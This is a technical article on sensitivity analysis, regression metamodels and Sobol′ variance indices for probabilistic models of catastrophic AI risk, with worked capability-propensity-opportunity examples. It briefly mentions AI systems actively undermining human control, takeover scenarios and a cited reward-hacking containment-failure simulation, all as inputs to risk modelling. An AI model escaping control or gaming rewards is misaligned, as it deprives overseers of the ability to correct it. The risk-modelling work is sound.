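# Sensitivity analysis and metamodels for probabilistic models of catastrophic AI risk

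## What the risk models compute and what sensitivity analysis asks of them

A probabilistic model of catastrophic AI risk splits the path from AI development to catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability, and combines the steps into one figure, usually the probability of a catastrophe by some date. That figure is the model's output, and the quantities used to calculate it are the inputs. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the output. Analysts can do this with a metamodel, which is a simple function (such as a regression equation) that they fit to many runs of the model and then use to predict the output from the inputs.

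Nuclear engineers have used models of this kind since the 1970s. Recent interest in applying them to AI comes partly from regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on providers of the most advanced AI models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the code does not define those methods and that the field has no consensus on them.

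### Catastrophe and loss of control

The overall probability depends a good deal on how the modeller defines catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, is a subset of that. Jackson and colleagues report that California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The two death tolls differ by a factor of tens of thousands, so a probability of catastrophe means little without the definition used.

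Loss of control may or may not end in catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine control. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, also includes cases in which people passively cede control. The EU code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording leaves open whether humans can regain that ability.

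Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared such definitions and found that they differ on this point and on how capable the AI has to be. They propose grading events by severity and persistence instead. Deviations are the lowest grade, and people can contain them fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. A model of bounded loss of control should give a higher probability than a model of strict loss of control, even if their makers agree about everything else. Most of the consensus documents use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

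The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for such an event: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. All three have to hold at once, so it is natural to model the event's probability as a product.

### Three forms of model

The simplest model is a chain. It multiplies the probabilities of n steps:

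P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₂ is the probability of the second step given that the first has happened, p₃ is the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) stresses that with conditional probabilities the product is exact by the chain rule of probability. The steps therefore need not be independent. The danger is in the elicitation, because an expert who estimates the fourth step without really imagining that the first three have happened gives the wrong number. The best-known chain in this field is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument about power-seeking AI.

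Trees allow several routes to the bad outcome, whereas a chain has only one. A fault tree starts from the undesired event and works backwards through AND gates, where every cause must be present, and OR gates, where any one is enough. An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forwards, branching on whether each safeguard holds or fails. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of both was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which estimated the probability of catastrophic accidents at nuclear plants. A bowtie model joins a fault tree to an event tree at a central event, which in one 2026 model is loss of control.

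The modeller multiplies probabilities along each path of a tree, as in a chain, and adds them across paths, correcting for any overlap. If three paths have a probability of 5% each and no two can happen together, the total is 15%. If they are independent, the total is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, because more than one can happen at once. The difference is small at 5% per path, but at 40%, plain addition gives an impossible 120%, while the correct figure for independent paths is 78%.

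Chains and trees mostly describe a system at one moment. Jackson and colleagues object that a fixed diagram leaves out how defenders adapt, mitigations arrive, and attackers change tactics. A simulation over time can include these changes. The modeller chooses quantities that change, specifies the rates at which they increase or decrease one another, and has a computer update them step by step. In *dynamical models of ai governability*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, the quantities include pools of cooperative and uncooperative AI. The rates cover how effectively each pool propagates itself, how often cooperative development leaks uncooperative systems, and how much misbehaviour people detect and how fast they correct it. The simulation produces a set of trajectories. To get something like a risk figure from them, EleutherAI checks whether uncooperative AI labour rises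 above 10%, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. The more realistic model also needs more inputs, each with its own uncertainty.

Larger projects combine these forms. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main disagreements about advanced AI, from how high-level machine intelligence might be reached to takeover scenarios. It uses software that can take probability estimates at the map's nodes.

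### Chance and ignorance

The inputs of an AI risk model involve second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a probability itself. Chance may play some part in whether humans lose control, but most of the difficulty is that nobody knows the probability. Similarly, a bent coin has some definite probability of landing heads, but nobody knows it before throwing the coin many times. With a fair die, the probability of a six is already known to be one in six, and further study would not improve that forecast.

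AI researchers' estimates of existential risk vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the answers of 1,321 AI researchers as its human comparison. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The spread across people only roughly approximates any one person's uncertainty, since some of the researchers may have felt quite sure, but it is usually what modellers have.

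Monte Carlo simulation carries the ignorance through to the output. Take a chain of two steps, with invented figures. Input a is the probability that developers build AI systems able to escape human control. The modeller is fairly confident that it lies between 70% and 90%. Input b is the probability that loss of control follows if they do, and here the modeller can only say somewhere between 5% and 35%. The procedure takes two lines:

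1. Draw a at random between 0.70 and 0.90, and b at random between 0.05 and 0.35.
2. Record P = a × b, and return to line 1.

One pass might draw 0.74 and 0.31 and record 22.9%. The next might draw 0.88 and 0.09 and record 7.9%. Each pass computes a probability and does not simulate a catastrophe. After many thousands of passes, the recorded values average 16%, and nine in ten of them fall between about 5% and 27%. Someone placing a single bet on the event needs only the 16%, which here is also the product of the two midpoints. The spread matters to someone who could still learn more before betting, because it shows how far the 16% might move.

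The two lines implicitly assume that every value within a range is equally likely and that a and b are independent, so a high draw of a gives no reason to expect a high draw of b. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since AI capabilities tend to rise together.

### No track record to check against

An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, because the events have not happened and the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Waiting for enough catastrophes to test the model would defeat its purpose. Tegmark and colleagues describe the policy version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Even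 a single outcome would reveal little about the model's accuracy. If a model gives a 16% probability of losing control, both keeping control and losing it are consistent with that estimate.

Modellers can still check parts of a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing individual inputs with the results of randomised trials, such as those that measure how much an AI system helps novices with a hacking task. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies several behavioural factors into a loss-of-control score for each AI model and compares the scores with what happened in long simulated scenarios in contained environments. The overall correlation was 0.57, which is decent evidence that the score carries some information about which systems fail in the simulations. This result doesn't establish whether the real-world probability of loss of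 control is 1% or 30%.

Sensitivity analysis partly substitutes for the missing record. An error in an input matters less if the output hardly changes when that input varies widely, and the model is at least coherent if the ranking of inputs stays the same whichever experts supply the numbers. A model with a missing step can have both properties, and Jackson and colleagues caution that neither guarantees accuracy.

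### Three questions about an input

"The result is sensitive to this input" can mean at least three things. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, trace much of the confusion to modellers who mix up uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the output is, with sensitivity analysis, which attributes that uncertainty to its sources. Economists commonly call uncertainty analysis "sensitivity analysis". The two-step chain is enough to show how the meanings differ.

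*How far does the output move if the input moves?* The answer depends only on the formula and the starting point. At the midpoints, a is 80%, b is 20% and the output is 16%. Halving either a or b reduces the output to 8%. Someone choosing between two safety measures, each able to halve the probability of one step, needs this answer and can then compare the measures' costs.

*How much of the output's uncertainty does the input cause?* The answer depends on the inputs' ranges as well as the formula. If a perfect study fixed a at 80%, nine in ten of the Monte Carlo values would still fall between about 5% and 27%, almost the same range as before. A study that fixed b at 20% would shrink the range to between 14% and 18%. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from b, even though the two inputs tied in the previous comparison.

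An analyst can also ask *whether learning an input would change a decision*, which requires specifying the decision. Suppose a regulator forbids a deployment when the expected probability of loss of control is above 20%, a limit that would be far too lax in practice. The current estimate is 16%, so the regulator permits the deployment. Learning a could only move the estimate to somewhere between 14% and 18%, which would not change the decision. Learning b would push the estimate past the limit if b turned out to be above 25%, which has a probability of one in three. This agrees with the ranking by uncertainty. But if the limit were 15%, the regulator would start by forbidding the deployment, and learning a would reverse that decision in a quarter of cases, even though a causes hardly any of the spread. If the limit were 2%, learning either input would be of no use to this regulator, because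 no combination of inputs brings the output below 3.5%.

### Why moving one input at a time is not enough

The usual way to do a sensitivity analysis is to set every input to its base value, change one, record the change in the output, reset that input, and repeat with the next. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of models for valuing investments, calls this one-at-a-time analysis the simplest and most common method. It is appealing because any change in the output must come from the one input that was changed.

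Applied to a chain, it produces a tie. Halving any factor of a product halves the product, so with six steps, or sixty, every step looks equally important. The tie reflects multiplication and contains no information about AI. Moving each input by the same number of percentage points breaks the tie, but in an unhelpful way. Five points added to a raise the output from 16% to 17%, and five points added to b raise it to 20%, simply because b is the smaller number. The least likely step always comes first on this measure, however well people understand it. (Trees behave a little better. Halving a path that contributes 10 points to the total removes 5 points, and halving a path that contributes 1 removes half a point, so the paths fall into an order. The steps within a path still tie.)

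A more careful analyst moves each input across its whole range and draws the results as a tornado diagram, with one bar per input and the longest bar on top. In the two-step example, the bar for *a* runs from 14% to 18% and the bar for *b* from 4% to 28%, so the diagram correctly ranks *b* above *a*.

One-at-a-time analysis works less well as the chain gets longer. Suppose a chain has six steps, each with a base value of 40% and a range from 10% to 70%. At the base values the output is 0.4%. Moving any one step to the top of its range raises the output to 0.7%, the highest figure a one-at-a-time analysis can show. With all six at the top of their ranges, the output is 11.8%. If the six inputs vary independently, about one Monte Carlo draw in six exceeds 0.7%. One-at-a-time analysis misses these higher outputs because the inputs interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of the others.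 Raising one step from 10% to 70% adds 0.6 percentage points when the other five are at 40%, but 10 points when they are at 70%.

Saltelli and colleagues give a geometric version of the argument. All possible combinations of inputs form a cube, with the base values at its centre. Changing one input at a time never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, so it never comes near the corners. That sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions, 8% in six, and 0.25% in ten. They conclude that one-at-a-time analysis is perfunctory unless someone has shown that the model is linear, which a chain of probabilities is not.

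The alternative is global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges and then divides the variation in the output among them. Usable methods have existed for decades. *sensobol* (2021), which describes a software package for these methods, attributes their slow uptake partly to a lack of skills, resources or awareness, and partly to their "destructive honesty". By this it means that varying all the inputs at once may produce a range of results too wide to be much use in making policy.

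## Ranking inputs with a regression metamodel

The simplest way to divide up the output's variation among the inputs is to fit a regression to the model's own runs. A Monte Carlo simulation already produces a table with one row per run, listing the inputs drawn and the output computed. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the inputs that comes closest to the outputs. This weighted sum is the metamodel, and its weights show how much each input matters. According to *Tutorial* (Barton, 2022), linear regression has the longest history of any type of metamodel.

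The version most useful for risk models comes from health economics. In *Linear Regression Metamodeling as a Tool*, Jalal, Dowd and colleagues (2013) looked for a clearer way to present the results of models that help health systems choose between treatments. They used a simplified model of a cancer cure, which computes the lifetime costs and benefits of three treatment options. They simulated 10,000 groups of patients with randomly drawn inputs and regressed the outcomes on those inputs. The results resembled those of one-at-a-time analysis but were more reliable, because the regression used all the values drawn for each input rather than a few chosen ones.

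### The steps, and an example

The procedure has four steps:

1. Do a Monte Carlo simulation of several thousand runs, keeping the inputs drawn in each run as well as the output.
2. Standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a value of 1 means "one standard deviation above average".
3. Regress the output on the standardised inputs and read off the coefficients.
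4. Use the fitted equation to predict runs that played no part in the fitting, and compare the predictions with what the model computed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity. In a hypothetical model with invented figures, risk is the product of their three probabilities, which are assumed to be independent. Capability has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Propensity has a mean of 0.4 and opportunity a mean of 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Mean risk is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 6.4%.

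This example is a product of three numbers, which is too simple to need a metamodel. But its regression coefficients can be worked out exactly, so we can see what the regression picks up and what it misses.

Start with the slope for capability. Fix capability at some value and average over everything the other two inputs might be. Because the inputs are independent, average risk is capability × 0.4 × 0.2, which is a straight line with a slope of 0.08. The slope for propensity is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and for opportunity it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Multiplying each slope by the input's standard deviation gives the change in risk for a change of one standard deviation: 1.28 percentage points for capability, 3.2 for propensity and 6.4 for opportunity. With enough runs, the regression therefore converges on

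risk (in %) ≈ 6.4 + 1.28 × capability + 3.2 × propensity + 6.4 × opportunity

where the three inputs are in standardised form. The intercept is the risk with every input at its mean, which is why Jalal and colleagues read it as the base case.

Suppose one run draws 0.9 for capability, 0.3 for propensity and 0.5 for opportunity. In standardised form these are 0.625, −0.5 and 1.5, and the equation predicts a risk of 15.2%. The model gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 13.5%, so the equation is off by 1.7 percentage points, which is fairly typical for a draw not too far from the middle.

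To get standardised regression coefficients, the analyst also has to express the output in standard deviations. For a product of independent inputs, the average squared output is the product of the inputs' average squares. An input's average square is its squared mean plus its variance, which gives 0.6656, 0.20 and 0.08 for the three inputs and a product of 0.01065. Subtracting the square of the mean risk, 0.064² = 0.0041, leaves a variance of 0.00655, so the standard deviation of risk is 0.081, or 8.1 percentage points. Dividing 1.28, 3.2 and 6.4 by 8.1 gives the coefficients.

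| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Standardised coefficient | Coefficient squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| Propensity | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.156 |
| Opportunity | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.625 |

When the inputs are independent, the square of an input's coefficient is the share of the output's variance that the input explains through the linear equation (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014, *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*). The squares add up to R², the share that the whole equation explains. Here R² is 0.81, and opportunity accounts for more than three quarters of it.

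### Why relative uncertainty sets the ranking

The inputs' ranking follows their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean and is shown in the fourth column. The regression coefficients of 0.16, 0.40 and 0.79 are in the same proportion as the coefficients of variation, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The standard deviation alone does not predict the ranking. Propensity and opportunity have the same standard deviation, but one has twice the regression coefficient of the other. Capability has nearly as large a standard deviation, but its regression coefficient is much smaller than either.

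This holds for any product of independent inputs. If cᵢ is the relative uncertainty of input i, then

standardised coefficient of input i = cᵢ ÷ √[(1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²) … (1 + cₙ²) − 1]

The expression under the root is the same for every input, so only cᵢ can affect the order. In the example, the expression equals 1.04 × 1.25 × 2 − 1 = 1.6. Intuitively, an input's importance in a product depends on the factor by which it might be wrong. Capability could plausibly be a fifth higher or lower than its mean, while opportunity could plausibly be double its mean or close to zero, which would double the risk or bring it close to zero.

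The ranking therefore depends heavily on the spread that the modeller assigned to each input. If a panel of experts cut the standard deviation of opportunity from 0.2 to 0.1, its relative uncertainty would fall to 0.5 and it would tie with propensity at 0.63, without any change in the formula or the mean risk. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on three environmental simulators and found that the choice of input ranges was extremely important. Some combinations of inputs to a crop model produced plants with an unrealistic amount of leaf, so the team had to tighten the ranges. They cite a proposal for a "sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis", which repeats the analysis under many plausible sets of ranges. This seems especially worthwhile for AI risk, where the ranges are mostly opinion.

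The ranking also depends on how the analyst scales the inputs. Jalal, Dowd and colleagues (2012), in an earlier conference abstract on two published models of rheumatoid arthritis treatment, scaled inputs in two ways, one of which was the percentage deviation from the baseline value. On that scale the three inputs in the example would tie, as they do in one-at-a-time analysis. Standardising breaks the tie because it accounts for how uncertain each input is.

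(Some authors use the term "standardised regression coefficient" for something slightly different. Newman and colleagues apply it to the absolute t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. It can serve for ranking, but it grows with the number of runs, so its size can't be compared between studies.)

### What R² leaves out, and when to worry about it

The equation misses 19% of the variance in the example. All of that is interaction, since a weighted sum has to give each input the same effect whatever values the others take. (Variance indices can assign the missing share to particular inputs.)

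Newman and colleagues repeat a common rule of thumb that R² should be at least 0.7 before anyone uses the coefficients to rank inputs. The example meets this threshold, but longer chains often won't. With six independent inputs, each with a relative uncertainty of 0.5, the same algebra gives an R² of only 0.53. For a pure product the ranking is still correct, because the coefficients stay proportional to relative uncertainty however low R² is. So the rule is stricter than necessary for chains. It makes more sense for models whose structure is too complicated to check by hand, where a low R² could be caused by something that, unlike multiplication, makes the ranking wrong.

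When a regression fits poorly, one option is to add terms such as the square of each input and the product of each pair. Newman and colleagues tried this where R² was below 0.7, and the fit often improved little. The extra terms also make the result harder to read, because each input's importance is spread over several coefficients that have to be combined somehow.

Economists disagree about how useful plain linear regression is. Jalal and colleagues call it simple yet powerful. Degeling, IJzerman and colleagues (2020), in *Introduction to Metamodeling for Reducing Computational Burden of Advanced Analyses*, say it is unlikely to be useful for health economic models, which tend to have complex and nonlinear interactions. Most of this disagreement goes away once the purpose is clear. *Metamodeling in Health Economics and Outcomes Research*, an explainer from the professional society ISPOR,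 separates two uses of metamodels: understanding a model, and replacing it with something faster. Degeling and colleagues are concerned with speed. Their example is an analysis that needs 12.5 million runs of a one-minute simulation, which would take an eight-core desktop computer more than 1,000 days, or about two days with a metamodel. A metamodel that replaces the original model has to be accurate everywhere, whereas one used to rank inputs only needs to put the coefficients in the right order. Most published AI risk chains already run in a fraction of a second, so almost the only reason to build metamodels of them is to understand them.

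### Testing on runs held back

An equation can fit the runs it was built from better than it predicts new runs of the model, especially when there are many inputs and few runs. Degeling and colleagues therefore recommend two sets of runs, one for fitting and one for testing. If the inputs are drawn purely at random, the analyst can hold back part of one large set of runs for testing. If the draws are spaced to cover the ranges evenly, removing some leaves gaps, so it is better to generate the test set separately. Degeling and colleagues suggest starting with ten runs per input and adding more until the accuracy is acceptable.

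Ten runs per input would give only 30 runs in the three-input example, too few for a reliable ranking. Iooss and Lemaître fitted a flood model with 100 runs and warn that the values can change noticeably from one random sample to the next. When runs take almost no computing time, there's little reason not to use 10,000.

Pouwels, Kroeze and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Health Economic Models With the Probabilistic Analysis Check dashBOARD*, fitted a linear regression to 7,500 runs of a cancer model with 12 inputs and tested it on another 2,500. The output was the net benefit of a new treatment in euros, valuing each year of healthy life gained at €80,000. On the test runs, R² was 0.86 and the regression's mean prediction was −€10,159, close to the model's mean of −€10,225. But the average error on a single run was about €2,470, and the largest was almost €27,800. The predictions were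 least accurate in the runs where the treatment was worth its cost, which the researchers attribute to unlikely and extreme combinations of inputs.

The same thing happens in the three-input example, where it matters more because the extreme combinations are the dangerous ones. With all three inputs at 1, the model gives a risk of 100% and the equation predicts 43%. At the low end, the equation can predict negative risks, which are impossible. With capability at 0.8, propensity at 0.1 and opportunity at 0.05, it predicts −3.2%, while the model gives 0.4%. If the inputs follow beta distributions (the usual choice for an uncertain probability, since they stay between 0 and 1), the equation predicts a negative risk for roughly one draw in five. These errors occur even though the equation has an R² of 0.81. Any reported probability that risk exceeds, say, 30% should therefore come from counting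 the model's own runs, not from the equation.

Degeling and colleagues point out that a metamodel cannot compensate for errors or bias in the model it approximates. Held-back runs can't reveal these problems, because the runs come from that same model.

### Regressing the logarithm of risk

There is an obvious way to get rid of the interactions. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

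log risk = log capability + log propensity + log opportunity

If the analyst regresses log risk on the logs of the inputs, the fit is exact and R² is 1. But the log and raw-scale regressions explain different outputs, so the exact fit doesn't make the log version more correct. The raw regression explains differences in risk between runs in percentage points, whereas the log regression explains them as ratios. A fall from 8% to 4% and a fall from 0.008% to 0.004% are equal on a log scale, but the first reduces expected deaths by a thousand times as much.

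The log-scale coefficients depend on the shape of the distributions as well as their means and standard deviations. With beta distributions, the standard deviations of the natural logs are 0.24 for capability, 0.65 for propensity and 1.80 for opportunity, and the standard deviation of log risk is 1.93. Dividing each input's standard deviation by that of log risk gives coefficients of 0.13, 0.34 and 0.93. The order is the same as before, but opportunity now explains 87% of the variance, up from 62% on the raw scale. The increase comes largely from very low draws of opportunity, about one in nine of which fall below 0.01. These draws all put risk close to zero, so they differ little on the raw scale, but draws of 0.01 and 0.0001 are far apart on the log scale.

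Switching to the log scale can also change the order of the inputs. Suppose the modeller gives propensity an 80% chance of being 0.5 and a 20% chance of being 0.001, the value it would have if the whole worry is misguided. The mean is still 0.4 and the standard deviation is still 0.2, so the raw-scale coefficients stay at 0.40 for propensity and 0.79 for opportunity. On the log scale, propensity rises to 0.81 and opportunity falls to 0.58. Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. The raw-scale ranking shows that studying opportunity would do more to narrow down expected harm, while the log-scale ranking shows that propensity better explains why some people's estimates of the risk are hundreds of times lower than others'. Such differences come up a lot in debates about AI risk, so log-scale results are worth having, as long as the analyst says which scale a ranking belongs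 to.

Another common transformation replaces every value with its rank, from lowest to highest. It helps when the output rises or falls steadily with each input but not in a straight line. *SimLab 1.1, Software for Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis, tool for sound modelling* notes that ranks usually raise R² but introduce some bias. As with logs, the higher R² measures the fit to the transformed output rather than the original.

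### Regressing simulated catastrophes

So far, the output of each run has been a probability. Some modellers then use that probability to draw at random whether the catastrophe happens in the run, and record only a one or a zero. This throws away most of the information that a sensitivity analysis needs, although it can feel more realistic.

An event with an average probability of 6.4% has a variance of 0.064 × 0.936 = 0.0599 when recorded as one or zero. The inputs can account only for the variance in risk, which is 0.00655. No metamodel could therefore explain more than about 11% of the variance in outcomes (0.00655 / 0.0599 = 0.109), even one that reproduced the formula exactly. The other 89% comes from chance within each run. The linear equation, which captured 81% of the variation in risk, has an R² of 0.09 for the one-or-zero outcomes.

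The correlations shrink to about a third of their former size, because they are multiplied by the square root of 0.109. (With independent inputs, an input's correlation with the output equals its standardised coefficient.) Opportunity falls from 0.79 to 0.26, propensity from 0.40 to 0.13, and capability from 0.16 to 0.05. The order stays the same in theory, but with 1,000 runs the random noise in a correlation is about 0.03, so the estimate for capability would be hard to distinguish from zero. Estimating capability's effect reliably takes roughly 10,000 runs, even though the effect is quite visible in the probabilities.

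Rarer events make this worse. If the mean of opportunity were 0.02 instead of 0.2, with the same relative uncertainty, mean risk would be 0.64%, the ceiling would drop to about 1% and opportunity's correlation would be 0.08. Opportunity would still be the dominant source of uncertainty about the risk. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, September 2026) simulates an AI security incident. Over 100,000 runs, the strongest input had a correlation of only 0.09 with the yes/no outcome. Rare events can produce correlations this low even when one input dominates.

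Logistic regression is designed for yes/no outcomes and keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Pouwels and colleagues list it as a way to find the inputs that affect a yes/no decision. But it can't recover information that the simulation has discarded, so if the model computes a probability before drawing the outcome, the analyst should save that probability and regress it on the inputs.

### Where a straight line misleads

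A product of independent probabilities is an easy case for regression because risk always rises when an input rises. Other models have features that can produce a misleading coefficient or no coefficient.

*Thresholds.* Suppose a measure of AI capability is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and risk is 20% when it exceeds 0.9 and zero otherwise. This one input determines the output completely, yet a linear regression on it has an R² of only 0.27. The fitted line rises steadily from −3.4% to 7.4%, so it misses the jump at 0.9 and understates the risk above it by almost two thirds. Plotting the output against each input would reveal the jump.

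*Effects that change direction.* Iooss and Lemaître analyse a model of a river dyke in which one output is cost. A higher dyke reduces the cost of flooding and upkeep, but above 8 metres it also costs more to build. These opposing effects cancel in the linear regression, and the squared coefficient for dyke height is 0.00. Using ranks raises it only to 0.06. Variance indices, which don't assume a straight line, attribute about 18% of the variance in cost to dyke height, alone or in combination with other inputs. The regression's R² was 0.70, which is acceptable by the usual rule of thumb. A model of AI risk could easily contain a similar effect, for example if slower development gives safety research more time but also lets less careful developers catch up. A coefficient near zero should therefore not be enough to drop an input from the model.

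*Correlated inputs.* The squared coefficients add up to R² only if the inputs are independent. Suppose an output is the sum of two equally uncertain inputs with a correlation of 0.9. The regression fits exactly, so R² is 1, but each squared coefficient is only 0.26, and they add up to 0.53. The remaining 0.47 is shared by the two inputs, and the regression has no principled way to divide it between them. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) pictures this as two overlapping circles and warns that some regression measures can be small for highly correlated inputs even when both have real explanatory power. In the example, learning either input alone would remove 95% of the output's variance, even though each coefficient is only 0.51. This matters for AI risk because a common cause, such as faster progress in capabilities, could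 raise the probabilities of several steps together.

*Extrapolation.* A regression describes the region that the runs covered. Degeling and colleagues advise against using a metamodel beyond the sampled ranges, and ISPOR adds that people are tempted to do so because new scenarios are so easy to try. A combination of inputs can fall outside the sampled region even when each input is within its own range. For example, a pessimist might enter 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three-input equation. Each value is possible under the beta distributions, but a sample of 10,000 runs would probably contain no draw with all three that high. The equation returns 35%, while the model gives 68%.

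## Measuring interactions with variance indices and flexible emulators

The linear equation for the product of capability, propensity and opportunity left 19% of the variance in risk unexplained. To see which inputs that 19% belongs to, write each input as its mean times (1 + c × z), where c is its relative uncertainty and z is the input in standardised form. Multiplying out the brackets gives

risk (in %) = 6.4 × (1 + 0.2z₁)(1 + 0.5z₂)(1 + z₃)

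= 6.4 + 1.28z₁ + 3.2z₂ + 6.4z₃ + 0.64z₁z₂ + 1.28z₁z₃ + 3.2z₂z₃ + 0.64z₁z₂z₃

where z₁ is capability, z₂ propensity and z₃ opportunity. The first four terms are the regression equation and the other four are the interactions. For the run with inputs of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, the regression predicted a risk of 15.2%. The interaction terms for that run add up to −1.7 points, which brings the prediction to 13.5%, exactly what the model gives.

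Since the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, and the variance of risk is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. That sum is 65.5. The interaction between propensity and opportunity contributes 3.2² = 10.2, or 15.6%. The interaction between capability and opportunity contributes another 2.5%, and the last two terms contribute 0.6% each. The propensity-opportunity interaction therefore accounts for about four fifths of the variance the regression did not explain.

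### First-order and total indices

Few models can be multiplied out this easily, but *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) describes a decomposition of the same kind for any model with independent inputs and finite variance. It has one term for each input, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. A model with many inputs has a lot of terms, so analysts usually report only two numbers per input.

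The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

where Y is the output. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when input i is known and the others still vary. The numerator is the variance of that average as input i runs through its possible values. For opportunity, average risk is 0.32 × opportunity, which has a variance of 0.32² × 0.2² = 0.0041. Dividing by the variance of risk, 0.00655, gives 0.625.

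The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ means every input except i. Suppose someone learned all the other inputs. The output would still vary because of input i, and the numerator is the average size of that remaining variance. For propensity, the remaining variance is the variance of propensity times the average squares of the other two inputs, 0.04 × 0.6656 × 0.08 = 0.00213, and the index is 0.325.

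| Input | First-order index | Total index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Propensity | 0.156 | 0.325 | 0.169 |
| Opportunity | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.188 |

The first-order indices equal the squared regression coefficients here because average risk is linear in each input. They add up to 0.81, and interactions account for the remaining 0.19. The total indices add up to 1.2 because they count each interaction once for each input involved, which means two or three times.

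The first-order index and the squared coefficient can differ greatly when a model isn't linear on average. In the earlier threshold example, where risk jumps from zero to 20% once capability passes 0.9, the linear regression had an R² of 0.27, but the first-order index of capability is 1 because capability alone determines the output.

First-order indices suit what Saltelli and colleagues call "factor prioritisation", which means finding the inputs most worth further study. Total indices suit what they call "factor fixing", which means finding inputs the modeller can safely set to a constant, because an input can have no effect by itself and still matter a great deal. Suppose two rival states each independently have a 50% chance of having advanced AI, and risk is 10% if exactly one has it and 2% if both or neither do. Learning whether one state has it leaves the expected risk at 6% either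 way, so both first-order indices are 0. Both total indices are 1, because once one state's status is known, the other's determines the risk.

A first-order index measures the average reduction in variance from learning an input's value, but learning a particular value can increase the variance. If a study found that opportunity was 0.6, the standard deviation of risk would rise from 8.1 to 10.5 percentage points, because the uncertainty about capability and propensity would be multiplied by a larger number. Any value above about 0.46 would increase the standard deviation, even though opportunity has by far the highest first-order index.

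### The closed form for a chain

The multiplication at the start of this section works for a chain of any length, provided the inputs are independent. Each term's share of the variance is in proportion to the product of the squared relative uncertainties of the inputs in it. Adding up all the terms gives the expression that stood under the root in the regression formula:

D = (1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²) … (1 + cₙ²) − 1

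The first-order index uses only the term that contains input i alone. The total index adds up every term that contains it:

Sᵢ = cᵢ² ÷ D

Tᵢ = cᵢ² × (the product of 1 + cⱼ² over the other inputs) ÷ D

In the example, D is 1.6, so capability has a first-order index of 0.04 ÷ 1.6 = 0.025 and a total index of 0.04 × 1.25 × 2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.0625. Sobol′ tested his method on a product of eight factors, two with a squared relative uncertainty of 1/3 and six with 1/48. The formula gives first-order indices of 0.329 for each of the first two and 0.021 for each of the other six, which match his published values.

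Both indices rise with cᵢ, so for a pure product they always rank the inputs in the same order. The length of the chain affects how much any single input can explain. With six inputs that each have a relative uncertainty of 0.5, every first-order index is 0.09 and every total index is 0.27. A perfect study of one step would remove only 9% of the variance on average. Nearly half the variance comes from combinations of inputs, so the question of which one assumption drives the result of such a chain has no good answer.

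### Estimating the indices by sampling

When no formula is available, the analyst can estimate both indices by comparing pairs of runs. The analyst first draws two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows. For each input, the analyst then copies A and replaces that input's column with the one from B.

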